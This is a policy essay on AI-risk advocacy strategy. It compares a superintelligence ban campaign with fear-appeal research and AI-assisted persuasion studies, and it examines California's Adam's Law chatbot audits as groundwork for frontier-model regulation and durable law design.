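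Supporters of a ban on superintelligence believe that nobody could control such a system, so making its developer publish a safety plan would achieve little. The actor Stephen Fry, quoted by Fortune (2025), said there was "simply no need" to pursue it. A ban is also easy to explain, and voters would notice if AI companies got it reduced to a reporting duty.

The campaign has brought publicity, and a bill from Sanders and Casar followed in September 2026, but no law has passed. Some activists hope that an extreme demand will at least make audits look moderate. Experiments that Brent Simpson and colleagues published in 2022 offer little support for that. A movement's moderate wing gained support when its radical wing used tactics such as destroying property, but radical demands did not account for the effect. A petition only makes a demand, and the main protest groups on AI have rightly renounced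 violence, so activists can't rely on either to produce this effect.

The strategy also depends on an international treaty, which is the hardest measure to secure. A ban in one country would leave others free to continue, and supporters who have signed the statement may have little else to do while they wait.

### What research on fear suggests

Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether fear persuades people or stops them listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. The studies compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of a comparison group. On average, the frightening messages moved people towards the recommended position by 0.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35). With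 an effect of that size, the average person who saw the message would be more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

Frightening messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures people that they can take the recommended action or that it will help. In one study, a frightening message raised smokers' intentions by 0.81 standard deviations with such a statement and had no effect without one. Individual studies vary a lot, though. In one on exercise, the strongest response came from women who had read no efficacy statement, but each sample had only 40 people. Overall, leaving the statement out weakened a message but did not make it backfire.

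Making messages more frightening did not help either. In 21 comparisons between highly and moderately frightening messages, the average difference in effect was −0.05 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Messages promoting one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, worked better than those promoting lasting changes of habit.

Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, advised against relying on fear alone, according to Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). Attitudes are also easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a later review of 54 articles, found only one study that measured behaviour, and in that study the frightening message did not change how many people had a tetanus vaccination. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes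 an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. So a particular message can backfire, even though Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no general circumstances in which fear appeals do.

Most of the messages in the health studies recommended something people could do to protect themselves. People can't protect themselves from an AI catastrophe the way they can get vaccinated against a disease, and someone asked to sign a petition for a worldwide ban may reasonably doubt that it will help. Asking people to phone their state senator before a vote on a particular bill comes closer to what worked in the health studies, because anyone can do it and it might make a difference. This idea is extrapolated from health research, and campaigners would need to test it.

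### Making a distant risk feel close

People may also ignore a warning because the danger seems to have nothing to do with them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system that helps people write a story about living through an event. Participants first answer questions about their lives. The system writes an opening that fits their answers, then suggests phrases they can accept or reject as they continue the story.

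Ashkinaze and colleagues ran two randomized experiments and registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. The first had 1,007 adult participants. Those who used the system on the main topic imagined waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second, with 894 participants, the corresponding group imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their daily lives. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story about the issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the system's advantage over each group in standard deviations.

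| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling close to the risk, against the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Feeling close to the risk, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for the policy, against the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for the policy, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not statistically significant) | 0.67 |

The system reliably made a risk feel closer, but it substantially changed policy views only on satellites. In the science experiment, it barely affected the views of people who already knew the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect on satellites because the topic divides people less. They also used different questions to measure policy views in the second experiment, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from the topic.

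Neither experiment was about AI risk, which has become familiar and partisan since the Trump administration's attacks on "doomers". The technique might therefore work less well on AI risk than it did on satellites. Participants write about their own lives, so the technique also suits disasters they would survive, such as an AI agent shutting down a local hospital's computers, better than it suits extinction.

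### Chatbot audits as a bridge

A law on a vivid harm could also help with catastrophic risk if it created something needed to regulate both. Independent audits are a good candidate. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed Adam's Law, which according to Tobey and colleagues is the only American law on companion chatbots to require both risk assessments and independent child-safety audits. OpenAI had already accepted the principle in January, when it backed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), that also required independent audits.

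*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires companies to have existing chatbots audited by January 2029 and every two years after that. They must also get an audit before releasing a major change that their own assessment shows to be riskier for children. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. The auditor checks whether the company has adopted and followed the required policies.

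This could help frontier regulation in three ways:

- Auditors: Adam's Law gives firms a reason to learn the work, and AB 1405 creates a public register of those allowed to do it. Xinhua reports that AB 1405 covers assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. If California restored the outside audits it cut from SB 53, it would already have a register and rules on auditors' independence.
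- Reporting channels: companies must let outsiders report dangers to children from July 2027, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by 2028. Many chatbots run on frontier models. A complaint about a teenager's conversation could reveal that a model's safeguards weaken in long exchanges, which would also matter if somebody asked it for help with a weapon.
- Precedent: if a company challenged the audits in court and lost, other states could require audits of frontier models with more confidence. A win for the company would make both kinds of audit harder to require.

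The two California laws, Adam's Law and AB 1405, are already connected. Legislators wrote the audit section of Adam's Law in two versions. The version that applies once AB 1405 takes effect omits separate rules on auditors' independence, presumably because AB 1405 supplies them.

But frontier audits may come first. Illinois requires them from 2028, and the Trump administration has told developers to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Child safety regulation might then rely on frontier auditors rather than the reverse. The two kinds of audit also require different skills, since checking that a chatbot limits a child to one hour per session is much easier than testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon.

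Legislators also weakened the audits before passing Adam's Law. An earlier draft, described in the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, required yearly audits, sent the reports to the attorney general and gave qualified researchers access to them. Under the final law, the attorney general routinely receives only a summary and must have cause to ask for the full report, which remains confidential. Outside researchers will therefore learn much less from these audits about how to conduct future ones.

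By about 2030 there should be enough evidence to judge whether the idea worked. It will have succeeded if the same firms audit chatbots and frontier models, if a new frontier law relies on California's register, or if a complaint about a chatbot leads a developer to fix the underlying model. A register full of firms that check paperwork and almost never find a fault would mean the idea had failed. It would be worse if companies used a child-safety audit to argue that they need no other. Adam's Law already accepts an audit done for another law if its scope is similar, and a carelessly drafted frontier law could likewise accept one that didn't cover catastrophic risk.

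### What alarm can cost

Frightened people may turn against whoever frightened them. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, in 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions: people stop thinking about the subject, become hostile to the speaker, or avoid and play down the threat. Lurid warnings made the campaign against "doomers" easier to run, though it also had political motives.

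Advocates may also lose credibility when a predicted harm doesn't arrive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and sceptics have brought up the episode ever since. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed or injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of AI warnings. Advocates can limit the loss of credibility by giving a probability for the harm and saying in advance what evidence would change their estimate.

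Attention can fade before enforcement begins. The first audits under Adam's Law are due two years after Newsom leaves office, and by then the legislators who voted for it will have faced other emergencies. Lawmakers also know far more about the last incident than the next one, which is why the TAKE IT DOWN Act left a gap for Grok.

Deliberately frightening people raises an ethical problem even when it works, and *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* notes that some researchers object to it in health campaigns for this reason. The objection is weaker when the speaker believes the warning, describes the uncertainty and offers a realistic response, because hiding a real danger to keep people calm would also be wrong. A campaign is harder to defend if it doesn't disclose its main purpose. The Future of Life Institute funds its ads openly and its petition is public, but a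 parent who sees only a one-minute ad about first dates won't learn that the sponsor also wants to ban superintelligence.

The New Humanist essay warns that people who fear extinction may come to see public debate, court review and expiry dates as luxuries. It cites a 2024 report on controlling the computing power behind advanced AI. The report's own contributors warned that such controls could "entrench authoritarian regimes". The essay probably underestimates how often alarm about AI has led to weak laws or none, but its warning applies to any proposal for permanent emergency powers.

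### Writing a law that will last

Review dates help with laws passed in a hurry. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The New Humanist essay recommends firm expiry dates instead, which the EU's AI Act lacks. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a law, but it also lets opponents end the law by doing nothing. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force is safer when a danger may go years without an incident. Expiry dates are better suited to emergency powers over individuals.

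General duties cover new products better than specific prohibitions do. Adam's Law lists many things a chatbot must not do with a child, including excessive flattery and asking for gifts. It also requires companies to look for any reasonably foreseeable physical harm and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk. Companies can use the list to see what to fix now, and the general duty still applies when a new product harms children in a way the list doesn't cover. But general duties are vaguer, which makes them harder to enforce and more expensive for small companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119* records trade groups' objections that the bill was too prescriptive and, for startups, too expensive. Detailed guidance that an agency can revise would partly address both complaints.

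Incident reporting gives later legislators better evidence than headlines. SB 53 lets both companies and the public report possible critical safety incidents, and Adam's Law requires companies to keep certain records of conversations about serious self-harm for at least three years. Counting incidents over time could show that a danger is growing before it causes a disaster, or that a frightening case was unusual. But the counts are useful only if somebody investigates the reports, and the frontier laws don't yet ensure that.

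Enforcement also needs money and people with a reason to act after media attention fades. Under Adam's Law, prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, with most of the money going to the office that brings the case. Families can sue for actual harm. Auditors' fees fund the register under AB 1405, but the agency can spend them only with the legislature's approval, so the register could still run out of money if legislators lose interest.
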